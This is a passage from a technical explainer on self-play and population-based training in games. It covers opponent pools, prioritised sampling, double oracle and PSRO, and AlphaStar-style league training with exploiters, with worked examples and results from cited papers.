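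pᵢ × wᵢ × η/(N × pᵢ) = η × wᵢ/N

The probability cancels out, so only the current version's win rate matters. Suppose the pool stays at 100 old versions, and the current version beats one of them in 90% of games and another in 50%. After 50,000 games against the pool, their scores will differ by about 2 points, and the system will draw the harder opponent about seven times as often as the easier one. League training has its own form of prioritised sampling.

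One weakness of the rule is that scores never rise. If the model forgets how to beat an old version, the probability of sampling that version recovers only as the other scores fall, which could take a long time if the probability had become very low.

The scores also indicated how fast the system was learning. When it improved quickly, the probabilities fell steeply with age, because it had learned to beat its older versions. Later, the distribution spread over many more past versions, which OpenAI took as a sign that progress had slowed. Cycling could produce the same pattern, since a model that cycles also keeps losing to old versions. A developer needs a separate measure of strength to distinguish slow progress from cycling. OpenAI had one, as it regularly rated the system against a fixed set of 83 reference agents.

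Reserving 20% of games for past opponents gives the model only a weak incentive to retain old defences. Suppose a tenth of those games involve a trick that the latest version no longer uses. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, going from always beating the trick to always losing to it lowers the model's average score by only 0.04 points per game.

Playing the same 20% of games against old versions would not stop an exact best responder from cycling in rock-paper-scissors. If the latest version plays rock, paper earns 0.8 from the games against it and loses at most 0.2 in the rest, so it averages at least 0.6. Rock can average at most 0.2, and scissors does worse still. Paper is therefore the best response whatever the old versions play, and the learner keeps cycling. This happens whenever the latest version gets more than two-thirds of the games.

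This split may still work well in practice, because Dota 2 is presumably much less cyclic than rock-paper-scissors and neural networks don't jump to an exact best response. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, but it came from a single training run with many other ingredients, so we can't tell from its success how much training against past opponents helped.

Developers still use similar splits. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained simulated robots to box, fence, wrestle and play air hockey. They chose the newest checkpoint as the opponent with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise picked an older one uniformly at random. After training, they played the final version against each of its checkpoints for 1,000 games in each of three runs. It won or drew more than half of its games against every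 checkpoint. No old version therefore beat the final one in most games, which would have been the most obvious sign of cycling.

The main drawback of a pool is the computing resources needed to run the old models. Rho and colleagues ran 4,096 games in parallel, and using a different opponent in each would have taken too much GPU memory. They therefore split the games into ten groups, assigned one opponent to each group, and chose new opponents every 200 updates.

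Playing against old checkpoints can also reduce the amount of training data. In plain self-play, the current model plays both sides, so a developer can train it on both, but a game against an old copy provides data from only one side. If 80% of games are self-play and 20% are against old copies, the same number of games provides 10% less experience from the current model.

### Tests with attackers and defenders

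The wind-farm study mentioned earlier, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, compared three ways to train a controller for two turbines against an adversary that corrupts its sensor readings:

- In the "arms race", each new controller trained only against the most recent adversary.
- In the second method, it trained against a "zoo" of all earlier adversaries and randomly generated sensor noise, with one drawn at random for each episode.
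- In the third, the controller and the adversary trained at the same time.

The researchers picked the best controller from each method, added one trained only on random noise, and tested them against the strongest adversaries. The arms-race controller performed best. Even in its worst case, it produced 7.9% more power than a simple strategy that does not steer the turbines to reduce their effect on each other. The worst cases reported for the other controllers were losses of 32% and, for the noise-trained controller, 39%.

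The zoo's controllers produced the most power in nearly all iterations under ordinary conditions, both with clean sensors and with random noise. After the eighth iteration, though, they too could no longer operate with clean sensors. The zoo's description mentions adversaries and noise but not clean sensors, and training against a pool can only preserve skills that are still needed to handle its members.

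As the zoo grew, each adversary also got a smaller share of the training. Every iteration had 250,000 steps, which all went to one adversary in the arms race, but in a zoo of ten each would get only about 25,000.

The result is a reason not to assume that a larger pool is always safer, but it is weak evidence that the arms race is better in general. The researchers report large differences between random seeds and write that other seeds would almost certainly give different results.

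Training against a pool of past strategies can also fail to stabilise win rates. Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, simulated an attacker trying to reach a target in a small computer network while a defender tried to detect it. They added both sides' current strategies to a pool every 50 iterations and drew opponents from it with probability 0.5. In two of three scenarios, the attacker's win rate settled after roughly 1,000 iterations. In the third, where every part of the network had weak defences, it swung back and forth more and more widely over 10,000 iterations.

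As in fictitious play, the average strategies may have improved while the latest ones kept oscillating, but a developer who deploys only the latest defender doesn't benefit from a better average. Hammar and Stadler conclude that a pool of past opponents is not enough in some scenarios.

A pool built from one training run is also limited to the strategies that emerged in that run. Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for a long time became good against particular opponents but did badly against agents from runs with a different random seed. To broaden the pool, they trained three agents together and drew each agent's opponents from the current and past versions of all three. For humanoid sumo, the best of these agents clearly beat the best of three trained separately. For the ant, the two approaches performed about equally, perhaps because different runs produced similar behaviour.

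### Replaying opponents and replaying data

A developer can keep old opponents' outputs instead of the opponents themselves. Researchers tried both approaches in generative adversarial networks (GANs), a leading method of image generation in the late 2010s. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two train against each other and can cycle.

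In 2016, Tim Salimans and colleagues proposed historical averaging in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. They added a penalty to each network's training objective:

‖θ − (1/t) Σ θᵢ‖²

Here θ stands for the network's current weights and θᵢ for its weights at each of t earlier steps. The penalty grows as the weights move away from their historical average. The method of Salimans and colleagues, loosely inspired by fictitious play, found the equilibrium in some small games where ordinary gradient descent cycled. But it averages weights, while fictitious play averages strategies. Averaging the weights of a network that plays rock and one that plays paper won't necessarily produce a network that plays each move half the time.

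A year later, Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues at Apple stored old images instead. They were training a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look real, and found that the network could reintroduce flaws that the discriminator could no longer detect. So they drew half of the generated images in each discriminator training batch from a buffer of earlier output, then replaced some of the stored images with new ones.

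CycleGAN, a widely used system for turning one kind of picture into another, adopted a similar buffer of 50 images in 2017. Each new image had a 50% chance of replacing a stored one, so an image stayed for about 100 steps on average. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, so the buffer protected only against very recent flaws. Reservoir sampling, which neural fictitious self-play uses, would have kept a sample of the whole run in the same space.

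Neither technique became the standard way to stabilise GANs. Researchers relied more on limiting how much a small change in an image could change the discriminator's output. From about 2021, diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and need no opponent, largely replaced GANs in image generation.

Stored images work for training a discriminator because a fake image stays fake however much the two networks change. The image also does not depend on the discriminator's current behavior, so a large, varied buffer can work almost as well as the old generators and takes much less compute.

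In a game with several moves, stored data is a poorer substitute for a saved opponent. A record of an old poker game shows only how the opponent responded to the raise the learner made at the time. If the learner would now make a small bet instead, the saved opponent can respond to it, but the record does not show what would have happened.

Old games also work poorly for some learning algorithms, including PPO, which needs fresh experience. In OpenAI's Dota 2 experiments, training slowed considerably when the data came from a model more than a few versions old. Using each piece of data about six times instead of once was even worse. That run stalled at a skill rating below 75, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a simple hand-written program scores about 105. OpenAI increased reuse by running fewer games, so less varied data may explain part of the damage.

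Playing against an old opponent avoids this problem because the learner's own moves are still new. Rho and colleagues also note that a fixed opponent is part of the learner's environment, so each game against one is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

A verifier that reads finished solutions is in much the same position as a GAN's discriminator. A wrong solution stays wrong, so the developer can store old solutions instead of continuing to run the provers that wrote them. If the verifier can ask questions, the developer needs the old provers themselves to answer them. Training a debater against past opponents also requires the opponents themselves, because they have to respond to arguments they haven't seen before.

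## How does a policy-space response oracle choose which past opponents matter?

In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the developer plays the saved models against each other, treats the table of results as a game, and draws training opponents from an equilibrium of that game. The idea comes from double oracle, an algorithm for games that are too large to solve directly. Sampling checkpoints by age, in contrast, ignores how they play. If a pool holds fifty near-copies of one strategy and a single copy of another, uniform sampling picks the first strategy in 98% of games.

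### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the double oracle algorithm using the example of a robot that has to cross a room while avoiding hidden cameras. There are far too many paths to list, but given the probability of each camera position, an ordinary route-finding program could quickly find the best one. Computer scientists call a program that finds best responses an oracle, and double oracle uses one for each player.

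Each player starts with a pool containing one arbitrary strategy. In every round:

1. The algorithm solves the restricted game, in which both players can use only the strategies in their pools. The solution is an equilibrium mixture for each player.
2. The oracles find each player's best response to the other's mixture, searching all the strategies in the full game.
3. If both best responses are already in the pools, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the new ones and starts another round.

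The stopping rule works because a strategy already in a player's pool cannot improve on the restricted equilibrium. If each player's best response in the full game is already in their pool, neither can gain by changing, so the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Every earlier round adds at least one strategy, so in a finite game the algorithm must stop, at worst when the pools contain every strategy.

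The developer can stop before then, once the upper and lower bounds on the value of the game are close enough. As in fictitious play, the best responses give these bounds.

Many strategies never enter the pools, such as robot paths with long detours. On a map of 135 × 113 cells with 92 possible camera placements, double oracle finished in 30 rounds and about 18 seconds. Solving the whole game at once took nearly two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran low on memory. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, write that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, but they prove that some games need exponentially many.

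In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle finds the exact equilibrium in three rounds. Both players start with only rock:

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | a third each | every move scores 0 | 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock, so neither player has reason to choose rock and the equilibrium is pure paper. So far, double oracle has found the same strategies in the same order as naive self-play. Self-play would now return to rock, while double oracle calculates how to combine its three strategies. Fictitious play also combines them, but it can only change their shares by playing more rounds, and the shares were still slightly uneven after 14,851 rounds.

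### From strategies to trained networks

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adapted double oracle to games in which nobody can calculate an exact best response. In PSRO, the strategies, called "policies" in reinforcement learning, are neural networks. To find an approximate best response, the developer trains a new network with reinforcement learning, drawing a saved opponent from the mixture at the start of each game.

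The developer then plays the new policy against the saved ones and enters the average results in a table. This table defines the meta-game, in which each move is a choice of policy. If each player has ten policies, the table has 100 entries, and giving each player one more policy adds 21. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) played 3,000 games for each entry in two card games, a rate at which 21 entries take 63,000 games. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an average over 3,000 games is usually within about 0.04 of the true value, so the table may not show which of two similar policies is better.

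Researchers are still trying to reduce the training and simulation that PSRO requires. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) addresses the training of best responses, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the need for simulated games.

The last ingredient is a meta-strategy solver, a rule that turns the table into a mixture of opponents for the next round. Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are versions of PSRO with different solvers. Suppose a pool contains four policies, saved in this order: a beginner that loses to everything else, then rock, paper and scissors. Each method gives them different weights, and self-play puts all its weight on the policy that is still learning:

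| Method | Beginner | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Current learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latest checkpoint only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Double oracle | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |

Only double oracle uses the results in the table. It also handles duplicates better. If training produces a second copy of scissors, the two copies share scissors' third of the games. Uniform weights would give scissors a larger share than rock or paper, making the mixture easier to exploit.

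After training, the developer deploys the mixture, not just the newest policy. Lanctot and colleagues compared the two in a laser tag game, using a parallel version of PSRO. They measured how much reward agents lost when they played with agents from a different training run instead of their own training partners. On one map, mixtures lost 5.5% and the newest policies alone lost 14.7%. The mixture also did better on a second map but slightly worse on a third.

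### Why unused opponents stay in the pool

The equilibrium gives the beginner no weight because a sensible opponent would never choose it. The learner therefore skips the quarter of the training games that fictitious play would use on the beginner, but it also gets no reward for beating the beginner. Suppose the beginner opens with an odd move that no other policy uses. A learner that trains only against rock, paper and scissors will never see the positions that follow, and it may play them badly.

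Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to equilibrium strategies may not generalise to parts of a game that those strategies never reach. They therefore give every policy a minimum weight of γ divided by the number of policies. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each policy gets at least 4% of the games. In their tests on Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, γ = 0.4 produced the least exploitable mixtures, while γ = 0.1 exploited weak opponents best.

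Even without a minimum weight, an unused policy can become important again. In the rock-paper-scissors example, rock has no weight in round 2, but its weight rises to a third once scissors joins the pool, because rock is the only policy in the pool that beats scissors. If the developer had deleted rock after round 2, only paper and scissors would have remained, and scissors would have received all the weight. The next best response would have been rock, so training would have cycled. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle that is not yet fully represented in the population.

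Keeping old policies also helps detect forgotten skills, because every new policy plays all of them, including those with no weight. Suppose a new policy always beats rock, paper and scissors but always loses to the beginner. The next equilibrium gives a third of the weight to the new policy, a third to the beginner, and a ninth each to rock, paper and scissors. The next learner then meets the beginner in a third of its games, without the developer having to notice the problem or decide how much practice is needed.

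### Making the mixtures safer

The restricted equilibrium protects a player only against opponents in the pool, so adding a policy can make the mixture more exploitable. For example, suppose a game has three strategies, A, B and C, where B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2 points, and A and C tie. If both players start with A, exploitability is 1. They then add B, the best response to A, and the new equilibrium puts all its weight on B. C can now win 2 points, so exploitability has doubled, as it does in an example from McAleer and colleagues. The next round adds C and solves the game, but a developer who ran out of time before then would be left with a more exploitable strategy than the starting one.

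Their alternative, anytime double oracle, gives each player the mixture of its own pool with the smallest worst-case loss against any strategy in the full game. In the example, this mixture plays A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and it loses 2/3 of a point to either B or C. Exploitability therefore falls from 1 to 2/3 instead of rising to 2. It can never rise, because the old mixture is still available after the pool grows.

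Anytime PSRO tests its mixture of saved policies against one opponent that is training to beat it, because checking every possible neural network is impossible. As the opponent learns, the algorithm shifts weight towards the saved policies that do best against it. This needs no table of results, but the guarantee no longer holds because the opponent is only an approximate best response. In a simple game with continuous moves, ordinary PSRO took about five million training games to become as hard to exploit as its random starting policy, while the exploitability of the anytime version rarely rose. The anytime version can still get stuck if training keeps rediscovering policies that are already in the pool.

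Another problem is that each best response is usually a pure strategy, and some equilibria mix many of them. For example, seven strategies could form a ring in which each one beats the strategy before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. The only equilibrium plays all seven equally often, so double oracle has to collect all seven before it can reach that equilibrium.

A single mixed policy could do the same job, so *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds one in every round, alongside the usual best response. While an opponent trains against the current mixture, a second policy trains against that opponent. The algorithm then adds the second policy's average behavior over the round, much as fictitious play averages past moves. The second policy learns from games the algorithm would have played anyway, though training another network takes extra compute.

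In small poker, dice and battleship games, this made the early mixtures much less exploitable than those of PSRO or Anytime PSRO. Adding the second policy's final version instead of its average helped less. In later rounds, Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO. McAleer and colleagues therefore switch to the anytime method partway through, but they have no principled rule for when to do so.

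### More variety and more speed

PSRO stops finding new strategies once its pool contains an equilibrium, even if the individual policies are weak. In the disc game described earlier, three evenly spaced points near the centre are enough. Their equal mixture ties with every policy, so no best response can beat it. But against an opponent who always plays the same point on the rim, a policy 0.2 from the centre can score at most 0.2, while one on the rim can score 1.

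Balduzzi and colleagues designed rectified Nash responses to keep the pool expanding. Each policy with weight in the equilibrium continues training, but only against the opponents it beats or ties. Training rock against scissors makes it a stronger rock and moves it towards the rim, whereas training it against paper would make it more like scissors and move it inwards.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the methods in two games about dividing limited resources. For the same number of best-response calculations, rectified responses produced stronger populations than self-play, uniform weights or ordinary equilibrium weights. Uniform and equilibrium weights performed about equally well, so calculating an equilibrium brought no clear advantage.

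Ignoring weaknesses can also make the rectified method miss the best strategy in the game. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that wins 0.4 points against each of the others. Starting from rock, the rectified method adds paper and scissors. Rock then trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Rock itself scores 0.5 against this mixture and the fourth move scores only 0.4, so rock is the best response. Paper and scissors are also the best responses in their own training, so the method stops without finding the fourth move. Ordinary PSRO would find it, because the fourth move scores 0.4 against the mixture of all three and every other move scores 0.

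Pipeline PSRO aims to shorten training. In ordinary PSRO, each policy must finish training before the next can start. Lanctot and colleagues had already tried training a fixed number of policies in parallel, each against the ones below it. But the lower policies kept changing, which disrupted the training of those above. McAleer and colleagues found that this version rarely converged unless they gradually reduced the learning rate.

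Pipeline PSRO trains several policies at once, ordered from lowest to highest. The lowest policy still in training faces only frozen opponents, while each policy above it faces a mixture of the frozen policies and the unfinished ones below it. When the lowest policy stops improving, the algorithm freezes it and starts a new one at the top. The next policy in line is already partly trained and now faces only frozen opponents, as it would in ordinary PSRO, so the pipeline keeps PSRO's theoretical guarantee. With three policies training at once in Leduc poker, it reached a given exploitability almost twice as fast as a version in which all three trained against the same mixture.

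### Best responses written as programs

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, replaced reinforcement learning with a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote each best response as a computer program. They gave the model the rules of the game and either the source code or a description of the opponents in the current equilibrium, and asked it for a program to beat them. They added each new program to the pool and repeated the process for 20 rounds.

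The experiments used three methods for writing the programs. In the simplest, the model gets one attempt. In the second, it can revise a losing program up to ten times after receiving its score. The third uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly alters programs and builds on the versions that score well.

Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs that people had written for competitions. The table shows each mixture's wins minus losses per match, averaged over all 43 opponents, and its loss to the opponent that beat it by the most.

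| Method | Average result | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | +50.5 | 25.2 |
| Up to ten revisions, with opponents' code | +159.8 | 37.7 |
| One attempt, with descriptions of opponents | +130.2 | 66.7 |
| One attempt, with no information about opponents | +135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |

When the model got one attempt, information about past opponents made almost no difference to the average result but reduced the worst loss from 614 to 67. AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst loss, though its lead over the version with revisions is well within the variation between runs. AlphaEvolve also won much less from weak opponents because, according to Hennes and colleagues, the equilibrium gives weak programs little weight, so there is little reward for exploiting them.

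The worst loss to 43 known programs may understate exploitability, since an opponent designed to beat the mixture might win by more. The language model's training data also probably included text about rock-paper-scissors strategies, an advantage that the neural networks in ordinary PSRO did not have.

In the experiment, the equilibrium weights often settled almost entirely on the newest program, so a prompt that left out opponents with little weight might describe only one. Hennes and colleagues generally got better results by always including the five opponents with the highest weights. They suggest that a model shown a single opponent writes a program that beats that opponent but is brittle against others.

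In Leduc poker, the mixture from AlphaEvolve lost an average of 4.4 points per 100-hand match to a near-perfect equilibrium strategy, while PSRO with neural networks lost 58.4. It also won 110 points from an opponent that always calls, while the equilibrium strategy won 62. The programs in the mixture do this by estimating how often an opponent folds and adjusting their bets, and a developer can read the code to see how. But the test had only three opponents, and Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle games as complex as StarCraft.

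## What does league training add?

League training uses a population of agents with different goals. Some train to be strong in general, while others, called exploiters, train only to beat particular members of the population. All of them add saved copies of themselves to a shared opponent pool. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the fullest example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

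In StarCraft, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither sees the whole map. Each player picks one of three races with different units and buildings. Many strategies beat one another in cycles. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top human league, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked players.

### Who plays whom

Every agent in the league started as a copy of a model that had learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. There were 12 agents of three types:

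| Agent | Trains against | Adds a frozen copy to the pool | Goes back to the imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% self-play, 50% the whole pool, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiter (3) | the current main agents, or a mix of current and older ones while it wins less than 20% of games | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after every copy |
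| League exploiter (6) | the whole pool | after beating every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | after a quarter of copies, at random |

Two billion steps took about 11 hours. By the end of the 44-day run, the league had saved almost 900 players.

The main agents were the ones that later played people. If a main agent still beats the opponents it used to beat, and no past exploiter beats it often, the 15% of its games reserved for such opponents are self-play instead.

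A main exploiter, like a new policy in PSRO, searches for a best response, so it can succeed with a strategy that beats the main agents but loses to everything else. Resetting it to the imitation model makes its next search start from ordinary human play rather than the strategy it just found. League exploiters search for strategies that no agent in the pool can counter.

### Playing the hardest opponents most

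To avoid the games that uniform sampling wastes on weak opponents, Vinyals and colleagues used prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is the learner's win rate against an opponent, then

probability of playing that opponent = f(x) / (sum of f over the pool)

The standard choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. In a pool of three, the shares are:

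| Learner's win rate | Uniform | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

Main exploiters use the second function when they practise against older main agents. An exploiter just initialised from the imitation model would lose almost every game to a mature main agent and learn little from it. Struggling main agents also use the second function.

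The first function, (1 − x)², matters most when an exploiter has found a rare weakness. Suppose the learner wins 90% of its games against 99 members of the pool and 10% against the last one. Uniform sampling gives that last opponent 1% of the games, while the function gives it 45%. Once the learner wins half of its games against that opponent, the share falls to 20%. The league keeps re-estimating win rates, partly through separate evaluation games, so if the learner forgets how to beat an opponent, that opponent is sampled more often again, whereas in OpenAI Five's scheme an old opponent's score could only fall.

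The choice of function also changes what the learner optimises. With uniform sampling, it maximises its average win rate. If it learns in small steps from a fixed pool, sampling by (1 − x)^p trains it to reduce the sum of (1 − x)^(p+1) over the pool. With p = 2, an opponent that beats it 90% of the time contributes 729 times as much to that sum as one that beats it 10% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result.

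In rock-paper-scissors, prioritised sampling can help the latest version as well as the average. If the past opponents are equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors, uniform sampling gives a learner no reason to change. With prioritised sampling, a learner that plays too much rock meets paper most often, and small steps take it to the even mixture. But a learner that switches to an exact best response each time still cycles. Suppose it plays pure rock and opponents are weighted by (1 − x)², where x is its win rate against them, with a draw counted as half a win. It then meets paper in 80% of games and rock in 20%, so it switches to scissors, then to paper and back to rock.

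### What the ablations found

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in shorter runs with one race on one map. They first compared leagues with and without exploiters. Elo measures the main agents' strength on a scale where the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603. Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using an equilibrium mixture of its members.

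| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents in leagues without exploiters. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
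|---|---|---|
| Past versions, sampled uniformly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

In these tests, adding past opponents to self-play greatly reduced forgetting but raised Elo by only 21 points. Training only against past opponents made agents much weaker. Adding both types of exploiter raised Elo by 284 points.

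These numbers have several limitations. The runs lasted 10 billion steps, about 5% as many as each main agent took in the full run, so they give little evidence about cycles that take weeks to appear. The Elo ratings came from games against 57 test agents, 20 of which were league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run. A league that trained with its own league exploiters had probably practised against similar play. If the step limit applied to each agent separately, the leagues with exploiters also used more computation.

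Human data had a larger effect than anything in the two tables. Without it, main agents scored 149 instead of 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues used the data to initialise the agents, penalise them for straying too far from human play, and reward main agents for following openings from recorded games. All the tests of exploiters used human data, so they don't show what a league would achieve without it.

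The full run offers some evidence against cycling. At each point in training, the equilibrium over all saved players put most of its weight on recent ones, as expected if new agents beat the old ones without forgetting. The saved players formed about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains a little of the gap. If a quarter of the players were main agents, there would be 63 times as many trios with an exploiter as without, but there were about 15,000 times as many cycles.

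AlphaStar's human opponents did not know whom they were playing, and its final version played only 30 rated games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games do not directly measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### Why a population might help

Czarnecki and colleagues used their spinning-top picture, in which most cycles occur at middling skill, to explain why training against a population of opponents works. In their simplest model, a game's strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so all cycles happen within a layer. The layers get wider towards the middle, then narrower towards the top.

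Suppose the middle layer contains rock, paper and scissors, and the top layer contains a single expert strategy that beats all three. A learner that only has to beat its last version can cycle through the middle layer forever. To beat a pool that contains all three, it has to learn the expert strategy.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this works in general for layered games. At each step, the procedure replaces one member of a fixed-size pool with a strategy that beats every member. It reaches the top if the pool is at least as large as the widest layer. A pool that starts above the middle can be smaller, because the remaining layers are narrower. This may be partly why imitating people helped AlphaStar so much.

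The proof assumes that the learner can find a strategy that beats the whole pool whenever one exists. It also doesn't establish how large the pool must be, because measuring the widest layer would require searching the entire game.

Real games don't divide so neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues also defined looser groups. The first group contains the strategies in an equilibrium of the whole game. Removing these and solving the remaining game gives the second group, and so on. If the pool contains a complete group, any strategy that beats the entire pool must belong to a better group.

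To test the idea, they sampled about 1,000 agents per game and started with a pool of the weakest. They then repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled in all the real games, but nearly all runs with pools above some critical size reached the best agents. In the disc game, no pool size prevented cycling.

The spinning-top shape is an assumption, and some games lack it. In Blotto, where players divide units between battlefields, good play requires mixing more strategies as skill rises. A three-card version of poker seemed to have a similar structure. The evidence that real games have the spinning-top shape comes mostly from small ones, including tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards.

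StarCraft also fits the shape, but the data came from AlphaStar's own league. The league's earliest agents look as though they were trying to lose, because later agents trained to beat them and the early ones never trained to defend themselves. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the data show the structure of the league and not necessarily that of StarCraft, so the result can't independently confirm that the game suited league training. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) gives separate evidence from chess players' strategies. Cycles were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700, well below expert level, in every year the study examined.

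### Cheaper leagues

AlphaStar divided 3,072 cores of Google's TPU chips and about 50,000 CPU cores equally among its 12 agents. Nine of the agents were exploiters, so three-quarters of the computation trained agents that nobody planned to deploy.

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to get similar results at Tencent with 144 GPUs, training for one race and one map. Their first attempt copied AlphaStar's design with one main agent and four exploiters, but its learners processed data at only a thirtieth of AlphaStar's total rate. In several runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few unit types.

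Resetting the exploiters was part of the problem. Giving an exploiter as many steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per attempt, but with fewer steps it could hardly catch up with a main agent that never stopped training. Han and colleagues made two changes:

- Some exploiters started from models fine-tuned on human games with a particular unit or strategy, such as an early attack with worker units.
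- Instead of always starting again, an exploiter could continue from an earlier one that won 20–50% of its games against the main agent. If there was none, it went back to its starting model.

The final league of one main agent and eight exploiters trained for 57 days. The main agent won all 24 games against two players at Master level, one below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. Week-long comparisons suggest that the new exploiters made the main agent stronger. But a separate change, which kept each agent close to its own previous saved version, also brought a large improvement.

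*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes an even smaller league, with one main agent and one exploiter. In each generation, the exploiter starts afresh, trains against the newest main agent and adds a copy of itself to the pool.

Another way to save computation is to train exploiters faster. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) does this by giving the exploiter feedback on every move, not just at the end of the game. After each move, the exploiter gets its normal reward minus a small multiple of the main agent's estimate of its own future reward from the new position.

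This sped up learning in tic-tac-toe and Connect 4. In a boxing game, it worked better than rewarding only the final result but worse than rewarding every punch that landed. Bairamian and colleagues also used it in a full league for the fighting game For Honor.

Relying on the opponent's evaluation has a weakness, because an exploiter is looking for positions that the opponent misjudges. In Connect 4, this evaluation looked only three moves ahead, and an exploiter that relied on it entirely ended up losing most of its games. The successful exploiter gave it a weight of only 0.01.

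Some developers keep the prioritised sampling and leave out the exploiters. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained simulated drones to catch another drone that was learning to escape. Each side played half its games against the opponent's latest version and half against older versions, sampled with weight (1 − x)². Training took about five and a half hours on one consumer GPU. In their tests, prioritised sampling produced policies that coped better with different opponents.

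Gavin and Bronz also replaced the win rate with a score that depends on how quickly the pursuers catch the evader. An evader that crashes counts as an easy win for the pursuers, so they rarely practise against evaders that keep crashing.

### What an exploiter can find that past selves cannot

A pool of past selves contains only strategies that the main agent has used. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft takes a long and precise series of actions, and using them badly loses games, so the agent sticks to ground units. Its saved copies all do the same, so it never practises against an air attack, however many copies there are.

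An exploiter that started from the same agent would face the same obstacle. AlphaStar's exploiters started from the imitation model, which could build every unit in the game, and, unlike the main agents, they quickly tried different combinations of units. This is consistent with main agents getting higher ratings when they trained with exploiters. But Han and colleagues' first league had four exploiters and still settled on a few strategies, so an exploiter helps only if it has a good starting point and enough training to find something new.

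An exploiter's failure can also be hard to interpret. AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Han and colleagues concluded from the same results that the exploiters could rarely catch up, and that their computation would have been better used elsewhere. Both explanations may be partly right. A longer search, or one from a different starting point, might have found weaknesses that these exploiters missed.

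When an exploiter finds a weakness, the main agent needs time to learn a defence. On the last day of Han and colleagues' run, the main agent won more than half its games against nearly all the saved players. The exceptions were a few of the most recent exploiters, so training ended before the main agent had learned to defend against them.

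## How many rounds can these methods need?

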